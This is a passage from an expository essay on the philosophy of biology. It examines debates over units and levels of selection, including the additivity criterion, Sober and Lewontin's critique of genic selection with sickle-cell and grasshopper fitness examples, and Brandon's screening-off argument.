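Sarkar doubted that variance could settle any dispute about units of selection, and the arithmetic above supports him on the dispute about genes and genotypes. Godfrey-Smith, the other critic usually named with him, understood the appeal of the additivity criterion. It would not be surprising, he thought, if a concept so central to the mathematics of evolution also had philosophical significance. It does have some, since a breeder can use additive variance to predict how fast selection will work over the next generation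 or so without knowing anything about the genes involved.

### Sober's populations without variety

Sober had also attacked the criterion, using an example about groups. Everyone in the first of six populations is one foot tall, everyone in the second is two feet tall, and so on up to six feet. Offspring are as tall as their parents, and each population founds colonies of the same height. The six-footers do best. This might be because tall individuals survive better, or because individuals of any height survive better in groups with a greater average height. Only the second would be group selection, but the two hypotheses predict the same results for these populations.

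If each group contains only tall people or only short people, measuring variance can't show whether selection acts on individual height or group height. Sober concluded that the additivity criterion fails as a definition of a unit of selection, because its result depends on which combinations of individual and group height happen to exist. The relevant question is what would happen if the groups were mixed.

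Lloyd replied that Sober's causal approach needs exactly the same information. Sober had suggested getting it by rearranging people into mixed groups and comparing six-footers in different groups. Lloyd pointed out that after this rearrangement, the additivity criterion also gives the right answer. Sober's other suggestion was to look for the source of selection in the environment, such as predators that prefer groups of small average size. Lloyd argued that a biologist who claims to have found the real cause this way must still show that the fitnesses behave as that cause would make them behave. She presented the analysis of variance as a test of whether a model of selection at a given level fits a natural system, not as an analysis of causation.

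She also gave a real case, the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits but became less deadly over time. Biologists disagreed about whether this was group selection among the populations of virus inside different rabbits. Those who thought the viruses within each rabbit were all alike concluded that it was individual selection, and those who thought they were mixed concluded that it was group selection. Sober said that his definition correctly classified it as group selection, provided that Lewontin was right about the facts. Lloyd answered that those facts were in dispute. Resolving the disagreement required finding out whether the viruses within each rabbit were alike or mixed.

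Her reply is convincing as advice about evidence, but it doesn't justify the criterion as a definition of a unit. The allele A from the discussion of Mayr helps animals that carry allele B and harms those that don't. If every animal in a population has B, the effect of A looks perfectly context-independent, but this is because of the population's makeup rather than how A works. A would still harm an animal that lacked B.

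### Interaction and the scale of measurement

The criterion also treats non-additive fitness as a sign that the parts depend on one another. That inference can fail even with excellent data. Suppose that one allele raises an animal's chance of surviving the winter from 50% to 80%, and that an allele at another locus does the same for its chance of escaping predators. If the two dangers are independent, the chances multiply, so overall survival is 25% with neither allele, 40% with one and 64% with both. The first allele therefore raises overall survival by 15 percentage points without the second and by 24 with it, so the effects are non-additive even though the alleles act independently.

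Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and removes the apparent interaction. But if the criterion counted fitnesses as non-additive only when no change of scale could make them additive, it would exclude some real interactions. Suppose two proteins have to bind to each other to protect an animal, and survival is 20% with neither allele, 30% with only one and 90% with both. The alleles plainly work together, but a scale that replaces 20, 30 and 90 with 0, 1 and 2 keeps the fitnesses in the same order and makes them additive.

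The size of the additive share doesn't clearly separate the two examples either. If half of the animals carry each allele, independently of the other, additive variance makes up about 97% of the total in the first example and 80% in the second. A biologist who saw only the 80% might reasonably guess that the proteins hardly interact. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016) makes this point in general, and explains that geneticists still use additive variance because it determines how strongly relatives resemble each other and how fast a population responds to selection in the short term.

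The objection about scale does not apply to the sickle-cell case. AS has the highest fitness of the three genotypes, and no change of scale that preserves their order can put the highest value halfway between the other two. The non-additivity is therefore not an artifact of the scale, whatever one calls the unit of selection.

### Attempts to replace the criterion

Many biologists now study selection on groups with contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth introduced to the field in 1987. They fit a regression, which estimates how an individual's fitness varies with its own traits and with those of its group. In the deer example, these would be a deer's own speed and the proportion of fast deer in its herd. If the herd makes no difference to fitness, the coefficient for that proportion is zero. The method distinguishes a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd without splitting variance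 into additive and non-additive parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that its inventors warned that it "alone cannot demonstrate causal relationships". It also requires variation, so it can't help with Sober's six populations.

Pierrick Bourrat, a philosopher of biology, has raised the prior question of who decides what the groups are. Someone could draw lines around animals at random, calculate group averages and then look for group effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that statistical tools "do not do the science", and that scientists have to apply them intelligently. That is a reasonable defense of the tools, but a definition of a unit of selection should give some guidance about what counts as one.

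One way to supply it is to ask what an entity is capable of, regardless of how much variation a population contains. An entity would be a potential unit if its character is not just the sum of what its parts would contribute on their own, and if entities with the same composition reliably have the same character. Suppose that particles live in clusters of four, which grow spikes only if they contain two black particles and two white ones. Someone who drew the cluster boundaries in the wrong places would find that some supposed clusters had spikes and others with the same mixture of colours did not, which would show that the boundaries were wrong.

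Neither condition depends on allele frequencies, so the verdict wouldn't change as S became more or less common. The second condition suits genotypes fairly well, at least while the rest of the genome and the environment stay the same, because AS people make both kinds of haemoglobin in every population. The first is harder to apply. A biologist can time a deer running away from its herd, but nobody can measure what an S allele contributes to survival outside a body, because it contributes nothing there.

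## Sober and Lewontin's argument that averaged fitness is not a cause (1982 to 1984)

Wimsatt had tried to identify what selection acts on by dividing up variances. Sober and Lewontin (1982), in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*, asked about causes directly. They conceded that gene-level models correctly predict the results of selection, but denied that the fitness values in those models represent the causes of those results.

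Their target was an appeal to parsimony. Biologists can represent all evolution by natural selection with fitness values attached to single genes. Some had inferred that the simplest theory is therefore that all selection is selection for or against single genes. The case against this inference runs roughly as follows:

1. Gene-level models can represent every change that selection produces, and their arithmetic is right.
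2. A correct representation need not say what causes the change.
3. Selection for an allele means that having the allele causes organisms to survive or reproduce better.
4. An allele causes this only if it affects fitness in the same direction in every organism that has it.
5. Some alleles, such as the sickle-cell allele, help some of their carriers and harm others.

It follows that there is no selection for or against such an allele, even when a gene-level model correctly predicts how common it will become. This conclusion depends on the requirement that a cause work in the same direction everywhere. That requirement is much more controversial than the claim that a model can predict well and still leave out the causes, which few people would dispute.

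The parsimony argument also applies to cases of group selection. Suppose that birds with a certain allele give alarm calls. Callers survive less often than the silent birds in their own flock, but flocks with many callers do so much better than other flocks that the allele spreads. That would be group selection, yet a biologist could still average the allele's fitness over all the flocks and find it higher than its rival's. If being able to calculate such an average showed that selection acts on genes, it would show this in every conceivable case, so it can't count as evidence against group selection, which Williams wanted to reject. This objection doesn't affect his separate complaint that biologists had invoked the good of the group where the advantage to individuals was explanation enough.

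### A population that loses half of every generation

The paper's central example is a locus where both homozygotes die before breeding and all heterozygotes survive. The genotype fitnesses are 0 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0 for aa, so every breeding adult is Aa. Half of the adults' eggs and sperm carry A and half carry a, and random mating produces all three genotypes again.

| Stage | AA | Aa | aa | Frequency of A |
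|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilised eggs | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Breeding adults | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Next generation's fertilised eggs | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The genotype frequencies alternate indefinitely while the allele frequencies stay the same. Each allele loses half its copies every generation, which gives it an absolute fitness of 0.5. Mean fitness is also 0.5, so each allele's relative fitness is 1. If selection is a difference in allelic fitness, there is no selection here.

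Sober and Lewontin concluded that selection is going on and that the gene-level model leaves it out. It is hard to disagree, since an egg's genotype completely determines whether it lives. The absolute fitness of 0.5 does reflect the deaths, as a genic selectionist could point out, but it doesn't show that only homozygotes died, which is what makes the deaths selection and not bad luck.

The example also avoids a weakness of the sickle-cell case, where the two allelic fitnesses would be exactly equal in a real population only by chance. When both homozygotes die, every survivor has one A and one a, so the frequency of A among the adults reaches 1/2 in a single generation from any starting point. The example resembles a real case in crested newts, where about half of all embryos die because they inherit two copies of the same version of one chromosome.

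### Why the calculation runs one way

Genotype fitnesses and frequencies together determine the allelic fitnesses, but the calculation doesn't generally work in reverse. With random mating, someone who knows the allele frequencies and the two allelic fitnesses has two equations for three unknown genotype fitnesses. When A is at 50%, for example, allelic fitnesses of 0.5 and 0.5 are compatible with any of these populations:

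| What happens | w_AA | w_Aa | w_aa | A in the next generation, if A starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homozygotes die | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Half of each genotype dies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Heterozygotes die | 1 | 0 | 1 | 69% |

When A is at 50%, the three populations have the same allelic fitnesses and their allele frequencies stay constant. When A is at 60%, it returns to 50% in the first population, stays at 60% in the second, and continues to spread in the third until a disappears.

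The genotype fitnesses can be recovered from the allelic fitnesses only with extra information. If the heterozygote's fitness is known to be exactly halfway between the homozygotes' fitnesses, the two allelic fitnesses and the allele frequencies are enough to calculate all three genotype fitnesses. The allelic fitnesses at two different allele frequencies are also enough, provided the genotype fitnesses haven't changed in between.

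Sober and Lewontin took the asymmetry as a sign that genotype fitnesses are basic and allelic fitnesses are an artifact of calculation. The asymmetry alone can't establish this, because an average can also be a cause. The temperature of a gas follows from the motions of its molecules, and not the other way around, yet heating the air still makes wet clothes dry faster. To show that allelic fitness isn't a cause, they needed an argument more specific to it.

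### Real and spurious frequency dependence

Sober and Lewontin pointed to the way allelic fitness changes. In the sickle-cell example, the average fitness of S falls as S becomes more common, although the chances of survival for an AS child and for an SS child stay the same.

The frequency of a trait does affect how an individual fares when a harmless butterfly mimics a poisonous one. Birds learn to avoid the shared pattern as long as most of the butterflies they catch with it make them sick. When the mimics become common, birds more often get a good meal and attack more. Each mimic is then in greater danger, although its own genes and body are the same as before.

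Fisher's theory of the sex ratio is a second real case, though Sober (2010) uses it for another purpose in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. If a population of 80 males and 20 females produces 100 young, the average male has 1.25 young and the average female has five, because every offspring has one father and one mother. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent with only daughters can expect four times as many grandchildren as a parent with only sons. With 80 females and 20 males, the advantage would be reversed.

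One can tell the two kinds apart by keeping one organism's genotype fixed, changing the rest of the population and checking whether the organism's prospects change. The mimic's prospects change, but the AS child's don't. A graph of average fitness against frequency slopes downwards in both cases, so the graph alone can't distinguish them.

This is a good argument if fitness belongs to organisms. But a genic selectionist can run the same test on a sperm that carries S. If more of the eggs in the population also carry S, the sperm is more likely to end up in an SS child, so its chance of leaving copies really is lower. Calling this frequency dependence spurious assumes that the child's prospects matter and not the gene's, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

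### "Grue" and balanced forces

Sober and Lewontin also compared averaged fitness with "grue," a predicate that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. In a simplified version, a thing is grue if it is green before the year 2050 or blue from 2050 onwards. An emerald that stays green stops being grue at the start of 2050, even though the emerald itself hasn't changed. Statements about grue things can be true, but "grue" is a poor word for describing what changes and why. In their view, the average fitness of S is similar, because it can change while the fitness of every genotype stays the same.

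The comparison with "grue" is a little unfair to allelic fitness. A rise in the frequency of S leads to the birth of more SS children, whereas a change of date does nothing to an emerald. Averaged fitness combines how genotypes fare with how common they are, and each of these can change. Composite quantities like this can be useful in a way that "grue" is not.

Sober and Lewontin also compare averaged fitness to a resultant force in physics, which is a closer analogy. If two tractors pull a cart in opposite directions with equal force, the resultant is zero and the cart stands still, as it would if nobody were pulling it. The resultant is enough to predict how the cart moves. But the ropes are under strain only when the tractors pull, and explaining why a rope snapped requires knowing the separate forces. Similarly, at the sickle-cell equilibrium, malaria removes copies of A and anaemia removes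 copies of S, in proportions that balance.

When the forces don't balance, though, physicists do explain a cart's acceleration by the resultant force. The analogy therefore supports the charge that allelic fitness leaves out causes more than the stronger charge that allelic fitness could never be a cause. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) himself draws a parallel with physics that supports this conclusion. Some laws of selection describe what makes one trait fitter than another, as the laws of gravity and electricity describe the sources of forces. Others describe what follows from given fitnesses, much as F = ma describes what follows from given forces. These laws need only average fitnesses, and he writes that they "provide causal explanations" of how traits are distributed, although the laws about sources give more detail. He was discussing the traits of organisms,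 but it is not obvious why the same couldn't hold for alleles.

### The same-direction test

The argument about averages doesn't settle when selection does act on a single gene, so Sober and Lewontin proposed a condition. They held that there is selection for X only if X affects fitness in the same direction in every organism that has it.

The sickle-cell allele fails this test because substituting S for A raises a child's fitness from 0.9 to 1 if the child's other allele is A, but lowers it from 1 to 0.2 if the other allele is S. In the example where both homozygotes die, A fails for the same reason, since it saves an egg whose other allele is a and kills one whose other allele is A.

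The condition allows a gene's effect to vary in size from one body to another as long as it doesn't change sign, which is an improvement on Wimsatt's additivity criterion. The allele that protects animals against winter, for example, can pass because it raises survival both with and without the allele that protects them against predators, even though the two alleles' effects aren't additive.

On this view, genic selection does occur. Sober and Lewontin accepted meiotic drive, in which an allele gets into more than half of a heterozygote's eggs or sperm, as an example. An allele for pesticide resistance would also count if it made every insect that carried it more likely to survive. They rejected the claim that all selection is genic. Biologists have to find out whether a given case is, and they can't settle that just by showing that an average fitness can be calculated for the allele.

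Taken literally, the test can give a result that depends on a single birth. In a population of 1,000 people where S has a frequency of 1%, random mating produces an SS child only about once in every ten generations. Where malaria is common, S benefits everyone who has it as long as no one is SS, so S passes the test. A single SS birth would then end selection for S throughout the population, which can't be right.

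Suppressor genes, which block the effects of other genes, raise the same difficulty and led Sober and Lewontin to qualify their condition. Suppose that an allele protects its carriers from a disease, except for a few who also have a suppressor. It would be odd to say that those few ended selection for the allele among everyone else.

If the suppressor merely cancels the benefit, a simple repair is to require that the allele help at least some of its carriers and harm none. The case is harder if the allele harms the few carriers who have the suppressor. Anyone who would allow a small number of reversals has to say how many, and when the sickle-cell allele has a frequency of 1%, only one copy in a hundred does harm. If no reversals are allowed, a single SS birth is again enough to violate the requirement. Lloyd's version of the additivity criterion had much the same problem with thresholds.

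### The grasshoppers

An Australian grasshopper, *Moraba scurra*, supplied the paper with a real example in which the reversals go further. Two of its chromosomes, known as CD and EF, each come in a standard form, ST, and a form in which a long stretch runs in the opposite order. The reversed form is called Blundell (BL) on the CD chromosome and Tidbinbilla (TD) on the EF chromosome. Recombination rarely breaks up these stretches, so each form is inherited much like a single allele. With three possible pairs for each chromosome, there are nine combinations. Lewontin and the cytologist Michael White had estimated their relative fitnesses in a wild population in 1960:

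| | CD: ST/ST | CD: ST/BL | CD: BL/BL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF: ST/ST | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| EF: ST/TD | 0.67 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| EF: TD/TD | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.07 |

Reading down the columns shows the effect of TD. In grasshoppers with two standard CD chromosomes, each copy of TD lowers fitness, from 0.79 to 0.67 and then slightly further. In those with two BL chromosomes, each copy raises it, from 0.83 to 0.90 and then to 1.07. In the middle column, one copy makes almost no difference and a second greatly lowers fitness. A rare TD chromosome would therefore tend to spread in a population where BL was common and disappear in one where BL was rare.

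The effect of BL also changes sign. In the top row, the first copy raises fitness by 0.21 and the second lowers it by 0.17. In the bottom row, the first copy makes no difference and the second raises fitness by 0.41.

Replacing the allele with the pair of alleles at its locus is enough in the sickle-cell example, but not in the grasshoppers. Of the three CD pairs, ST/BL is the fittest in the top two rows, a case of heterozygote superiority, but is tied for the worst in the bottom row. So there is no selection for ST/BL as such, any more than for BL. Only the combination of both pairs has a fixed fitness in the table. The figures are rough, particularly for the rarer combinations, but it would take large errors to remove every one of these reversals.

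The fitness of each combination is also an average, taken over grasshoppers that differ at thousands of other loci. If one of those loci also reversed the ranking, the test would rule out selection for any of the nine combinations, and we would have to look for a larger unit. In Hedrick's Kenyan figures for humans, the α-globin deletion reverses the ranking of AS and AA, so by the same test there was no selection for the AS genotype in that population.

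Sober and Lewontin could accept all this as a discovery about where selection acts. But with enough interaction between genes, selection would act on nothing smaller than a whole genotype, and Williams had pointed out that a whole genotype dies with its owner. Genic selectionists later responded differently, by treating the other genes that accompany an allele as part of its environment.

### Selection of and selection for

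Sober developed the causal side of the argument in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), where he distinguished two expressions that biologists had often used loosely. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average than organisms that lack it, whatever the reason.

He illustrated the difference with a child's toy. As *From Toys to Games* describes it, the toy contains balls of various sizes and colours and has four platforms, with smaller holes on each lower platform. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls get all the way down. Suppose that the smallest balls are all green. The toy then selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Repainting a ball wouldn't change how far down it could get.

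In a biological example, suppose that all animals with hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and that animals without hearts do neither. Pumpers and thumpers then have the same average fitness because they are the same animals. Sober concludes that there was selection of both traits but selection for pumping only. An experiment could in principle test the difference by muffling the noise while the heart kept pumping, or by stopping the pumping and keeping the noise. Similarly, when two genes always occur together, geneticists can disable one, then the other, then both, to see which matters to survival.

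Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected the distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They argued that if two traits always occur together in a population, there can't be selection for one and not the other. Only a mind that preferred one of them, or general laws about which traits are selected for, could make the difference, and they said natural selection has neither. Sober answers that they accept the ordinary distinction between cause and correlation everywhere else. For example, they agree that one can find out whether whisky or ice makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. Since "selection for" a trait just means that the trait causes reproductive success, to be consistent they must also accept such experiments on traits of the heart.

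The gene-level models do establish selection of alleles, because a difference in allelic fitness is by definition selection of the fitter allele. In a malarial region, there is selection of S when S is at 1%, selection of A when S is at 30%, and selection of neither when S is at 1/9. The parsimony argument is that because selection can always be described in terms of such averages, there is always selection for single genes. This is the same mistake as inferring from the toy that being green helps balls to fall.

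However, the toy fits some alleles better than others. A neutral allele can become common through what geneticists call hitchhiking, in which it is usually inherited with a beneficial allele close to it on the same chromosome. The neutral allele is like the colour of the balls, because disabling it would change nothing. But S helps or harms every child who has it. Replacing S with A in an AS child would remove some of the child's protection against malaria, and replacing one S with A in an SS child would prevent the anaemia. Denying that there is selection for S therefore requires the same-direction test as well as the distinction between cause and correlation.

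It remains unclear why a change of direction should matter so much. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argued that there are no laws about selection for traits, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on context. Sober replies that there are laws of gravity even though the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else. A genic selectionist could say something similar about S, whose effect is quite regular once we specify the other allele and the risk of malaria.

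Sober could reply that the sex-ratio case is different because all the parents in a population face the same sex ratio at any one time. Producing daughters is an advantage when males are in excess and a disadvantage when females are, so its effect reverses only between populations or over time. S raises fitness in some carriers and lowers it in others within one population in one generation. The difference is real, and it explains why the definition of selection for a trait refers to a particular population. It doesn't explain why variation within a population should stop an allele from counting as a cause when variation between populations doesn't.

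### Rosenberg's objection

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg criticised the 1982 paper in *Coefficients, effects, and genic selection* (1983). According to Sober and Lewontin's *Reply to Rosenberg on Genic Selectionism* (1983), he accused them of confusing a causal theory with a mathematical model. They replied that he had matters "precisely backwards." They had accused Williams and Dawkins of this very confusion, of treating a model that gives the right numbers as a substantive theory of causes. Their main point, they wrote, was that being able to represent evolution with coefficients for single genes doesn't imply that selection is always for or against those genes.

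Put that way, the point is correct, and it refutes the parsimony argument. It is also weaker than the 1982 paper's conclusion that selection does not act for or against an allele whose effects change direction. A genic selectionist can give up the inference from representation and still hold that such an allele is a cause. People say that seat belts save lives, although in a few accidents a belt traps someone who would otherwise have escaped. Anyone who thinks that statement is literally true as a causal claim has a reason to doubt the same-direction test.

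## Brandon's screening-off argument that selection acts on phenotypes (1982 to 1997)

Sober and Lewontin objected to allelic fitness because it averages over bodies in which an allele has different effects. The philosopher Robert Brandon developed an objection that does not rely on averages. It starts from the fact that droughts and predators kill whole plants and animals, and that genes affect which ones die only through the bodies they help build.

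### What selection can "see"

Mayr had already insisted in 1963 that selection favours or eliminates individuals through their phenotypes. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used this point against Dawkins in a 1977 essay, "Caring Groups and Selfish Genes". Gould wrote that however much power Dawkins gave to genes, he could not give them "direct visibility to natural selection", since selection can "see" only bodies. In a passage quoted in the blog essay *A Crash Course in Multi-Level Selection Theory* (2012), Gould added that Dawkins would need genes that caucus and form alliances, but that once so many genes work together through development, "we call the resultant object a body."

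The remark about alliances concerns interactions between genes, which Dawkins had tried to handle with his example of English-speaking and German-speaking oarsmen. The remark about visibility would apply even if genes never interacted. Dawkins had no reason to deny it, since the coach in his example sees only whole crews win or lose.

Biologists still make this claim. *The three dimensions of somatic evolution*, a 2020 paper on how cancers develop, holds that selection can act only on phenotypes, because fitness arises from the interaction between a phenotype and its environment. It adds that selection affects genes according to how much they contribute to the phenotype. Genes are therefore still connected to survival, but indirectly.

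Sober and Lewontin had made much the same point in reply to Mayr and Gould. Causation is transitive, so if a gene causes a phenotype and the phenotype causes success, the gene causes success too. In the same way, a gunman who pulls the trigger causes his victim's death, even though it is the bullet that kills.

Transitivity has exceptions. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but the boulder didn't save him. Similarly, a gene could make plants taller, which helped them survive, but also give them shallower roots, which harmed their survival just as much. The gene would cause height and height would improve survival, but plants with the gene would survive no better than plants without it. Where a gene has no such opposing effect, Sober and Lewontin's answer stands, and the fact that a phenotype comes between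 the gene and the outcome is not enough to support the visibility argument.

### The screening-off condition

The argument lacked an exact meaning for "directly". Brandon (1982), in *The Levels of Selection*, took a definition from the philosopher Wesley Salmon's work on statistical explanation, and he used it again in *Adaptation and Environment* (1990). One factor screens off another from an outcome if knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the outcome's probability, but not vice versa. For example, once we know the air pressure, we learn nothing more about the chance of a storm from a barometer reading. If we know only the reading, learning the pressure can still change our estimate, because the barometer may be faulty.

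Applied to selection, the condition is

P(success | phenotype and genotype) = P(success | phenotype) ≠ P(success | genotype).

Success here means actual survival and reproduction, which Brandon calls "fitness". He calls its expected value "adaptedness", while most others in the dispute call that expected value "fitness".

Suppose a plant's height depends partly on its genotype and partly on the soil. Plants of genotype 1 grow tall 90% of the time, and plants of genotype 2 only 20%. Tall plants have an 80% chance of surviving and short ones 40%, whatever their genotype.

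| | Survival if tall | Survival if short | Survival if height is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Genotype 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The last column is a weighted average. For genotype 1 it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, and for genotype 2 it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4. Someone who knows only the genotypes has good reason to bet on genotype 1. But a tall plant has a 0.8 chance of surviving whatever its genotype. Height still matters once we know the genotype, since a tall plant of genotype 1 is twice as likely to survive as a short one. Height therefore screens off genotype from survival.

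The same numbers support Sober and Lewontin. Giving a seed genotype 1 instead of genotype 2 raises its chance of being tall by 0.7, and being tall raises its chance of survival by 0.4. The product is 0.28, which is the difference between the two genotypes' chances of survival, 0.76 and 0.48. Genotype stops mattering once height is fixed because it affects survival only through height. Screening off therefore can't rule out genes as causes of survival. It can show at most that they are indirect causes, which is all Brandon claimed.

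### Why this is not the averaging objection

The visibility argument would hold even if every gene had the same effect in every context. For example, Sober and Lewontin could count pesticide resistance as genic selection, but on Brandon's view selection acts directly on the phenotype. If the resistance allele works by producing an enzyme that breaks down the poison, an insect that somehow had the enzyme without the allele would survive just as well.

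The two arguments also treat the sickle-cell example differently. Sober and Lewontin trusted the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS but distrusted the averages for A and S. In Brandon's argument, the state of the child's red cells is what matters, because malaria acts directly on neither the AS genotype nor the S allele. Replacing allelic fitnesses with genotype fitnesses would therefore not answer Gould's objection.

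Moving to phenotypes doesn't get rid of averages either. The 0.8 for tall plants might be the mean of 0.95 in sheltered places and 0.65 in windy ones, with half the tall plants in each. If an average over circumstances can't be a cause, then neither the fitness of tallness nor the fitness of an allele can be one.

### Groups, sperm and other levels

Brandon distinguished the question of levels from Wimsatt's question about units, and he thought the two were easily confused. A biologist could therefore accept that single genes are units of selection in Wimsatt's sense and still hold that selection acts at the level of the organism. On his account, selection acts at the level where the properties of entities screen off those of entities at other levels from reproductive success.

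The two deer herds from the discussion of Wimsatt show how this could work. Average survival was 84% in the mostly fast herd and 66% in the mostly slow one, but a deer's own chance depended only on its speed. Knowing a deer's herd helps predict whether it will live only if we don't already know its speed. So speed screens off the herd, and selection acts on individual deer.

Now suppose predators choose between herds and then catch deer regardless of speed, so that every deer has an 84% chance of surviving in one herd and a 66% chance in the other. If the herds are the same size, fast deer still survive more often than slow ones, at about 80% against 70%, because most fast deer live in the safer herd. But fast and slow deer in the same herd have equal chances, so the herd screens off speed.

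Selection can also act below the level of the organism, as it does in meiotic drive. A male house mouse with one copy of a t allele passes it to far more than half of his young. The male's own survival and mating success can't account for this, because the difference in success is between sperm from the same male. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists gametes, chromosomes and genes, along with organisms and groups, as possible interactors, the philosopher David Hull's term for the entities on which selection acts directly. The visibility argument therefore rules out direct selection on genes only in the ordinary cases in which one organism outlives another.

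### Sober's three targets and the first reply

Sober (1992), in *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection*, critically examined three proposals in Brandon's work. The first is that screening off captures what it means for selection to act directly on phenotypes and only indirectly on genotypes. The second is that it captures the biological problem of the levels of selection. The third is that an event in a causal chain is a better explanation than the events it screens off. Brandon, Mishler and colleagues (1994) responded to Sober on all three in *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection*.

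Separating the proposals was useful because one can be true even if another is false. Even the one about phenotypes and genotypes, the most plausible of the three, depends on what the phenotype includes. If genotype 1 also gives plants deeper roots, its tall plants will survive drought better than the tall plants of genotype 2, and height alone will no longer screen off genotype. One would also have to hold fixed root depth and every other trait through which the genes affect survival. Including more of an organism's chemistry in the phenotype makes the claim safer, but it also makes the claim exclude less, since a description of everything in the cell would include the DNA.

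Real populations can also fail the screening-off test. Biologists studying *Gammarus minus*, a crustacean that lives in caves, found evidence of selection for larger antennae and smaller eyes. The population's genetic structure did not support the view that phenotype screens off genotype in explaining the differences in fitness. The biologists still concluded that selection was acting at least at the level of the phenotype, so they evidently did not treat the statistical condition as decisive.

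Brandon's test can't separate genotype from phenotype when the two are perfectly correlated. If every plant of genotype 1 were tall and every plant of genotype 2 short, knowing the genotype would be as good as knowing the height, and neither would screen off the other. Sober had found a similar weakness in the additivity criterion with his six populations, each containing people of only one height. The natural remedy is to ask what would happen if the phenotype changed while the genotype stayed the same. Doctors do something close to this when they give regular blood transfusions to children with sickle-cell anaemia. The children still have two S alleles, but more of their red cells carry normal haemoglobin, and they have fewer strokes. This is better evidence for Brandon's claim than any table of frequencies, but it comes from an intervention and couldn't have been obtained from the probabilities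 alone.

The result also depends on how success is defined. Where there is no malaria, AA and AS adults are about equally healthy, but two AS parents can expect a quarter of their children to have sickle-cell anaemia. If the parents' success includes their children's survival, the parents' health doesn't screen off their genotype. Brandon's side could avoid this by counting only births and treating the children's deaths as selection among the children, which seems reasonable.

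### Nearness and levels

The philosopher Ron McClamrock argued against the proposal about levels in *Screening-off and The Levels of Selection* (1995). He pointed out that causes nearer to an effect generally screen off more distant ones. The pressure on a car's accelerator and the position of its throttle both predict the engine's speed, but once the throttle position is fixed, the pedal makes no further difference. The throttle screens off the pedal because it comes later in the causal chain, not because it is at a higher level of organisation. Phenotypes would screen off genotypes for the same reason, so Brandon's main example gives no independent support to his account of levels.

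This seems right, and it matters most for groups. A herd consists of its deer, so it doesn't come later than they do in a causal chain. When two descriptions apply to the same physical thing, neither is nearer to the effect, so there is no later stage to hold fixed while varying an earlier one.

McClamrock thought two features of complex systems could be used to rescue the test. First, the same higher-level property can have different physical bases. A throttle, for example, can be made of aluminium or plastic and use different types of valve. If these differences don't affect the engine's speed once we fix how the throttle controls the air, the higher-level property screens off the physical details. Second, the same part can play different roles in different surroundings. A valve above a carburettor's fuel jets is a choke, which makes the fuel mixture richer, but below the jets it is a throttle.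 We can therefore keep the part fixed and vary its role.

One can make both kinds of comparison with the herds, since different deer can make up equally fast herds and the same deer can live in a fast herd or a slow one. One can make the second kind with the sickle-cell allele, by keeping an S allele fixed and changing its partner from A to S. The revised test therefore reintroduces context dependence, which Brandon's original argument didn't need, and much of the dispute that Sober and Lewontin started.

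The revision also depends on how much of the surroundings counts as part of the lower level. Fixing the speed and position of every deer leaves nothing about the herd to vary, so the herd could never screen off its members, whereas fixing only a single deer lets the herd vary freely. The choice between these has to be justified by something other than the probabilities.

Van der Steen (1996), in *Discussion: Screening-Off and Natural Selection*, then argued that Brandon's group and Sober had both disregarded some problems with using screening off to assess theories of natural selection. The debate next turned to the theory of explanation in general.

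### Whether the nearest cause explains best

Hitchcock's (1997) *Discussion: Screening-off and Visibility to Selection* treated Brandon's argument as a reconstruction of Mayr's and Gould's and concluded that it was unsuccessful. According to Brandon's (1997) *Discussion: Reply to Hitchcock*, most of that article concerned explanation. Hitchcock questioned whether the fact that phenotype screens off genotype from reproductive success supports the claim that we should explain differences in success by phenotypic rather than genotypic differences. Brandon defended that claim and argued that two supposed counterexamples to it fail.

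The preference for nearer causes is hard to accept as a general rule. A tall plant may survive the winter because its height gets it more light, which lets it store more sugar. The sugar is a nearer cause of survival than the height. If two plants with equal stores are equally likely to survive, whatever their height, the sugar screens off the height, and the rule tells us to stop explaining survival by height. Carried far enough, the rule would favour explaining every animal's death by the failure of its heart or brain, which is true of nearly all animals but explains very little.

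Sickle-cell anaemia shows what explanations that cite only the nearest cause can miss. Some SS children die of infections and others of severe anaemia or strokes, but their abnormal haemoglobin explains why they are all in so much more danger than other children. Brandon could fairly say that haemoglobin is itself part of the phenotype. But it is a more distant cause of the deaths than the infections are, and here it gives the better explanation.

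Which cause explains best also depends on what we want to explain. Suppose the plants in the earlier example reproduce by runners, so each young plant has its parent's genotype. If 100 plants of each genotype start the season, on average 124 survive, of which 88 (71%) are tall. If all survivors leave the same number of young and the soil is as varied as before, only 63% of the young will grow tall. The height of the survivors doesn't explain that figure, because some of them were tall only because they grew in good soil. To explain it, we need to know that 76 of the survivors have genotype 1 and 48 have genotype 2.

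The parent's genotype screens off its phenotype when the outcome is the height of its offspring. A parent of genotype 1 has tall offspring 90% of the time, whether it is tall or short. Brandon's condition thus favours the phenotype when the outcome is the parent's survival and the genotype when the outcome is the next generation's height, and evolution by natural selection involves both outcomes.

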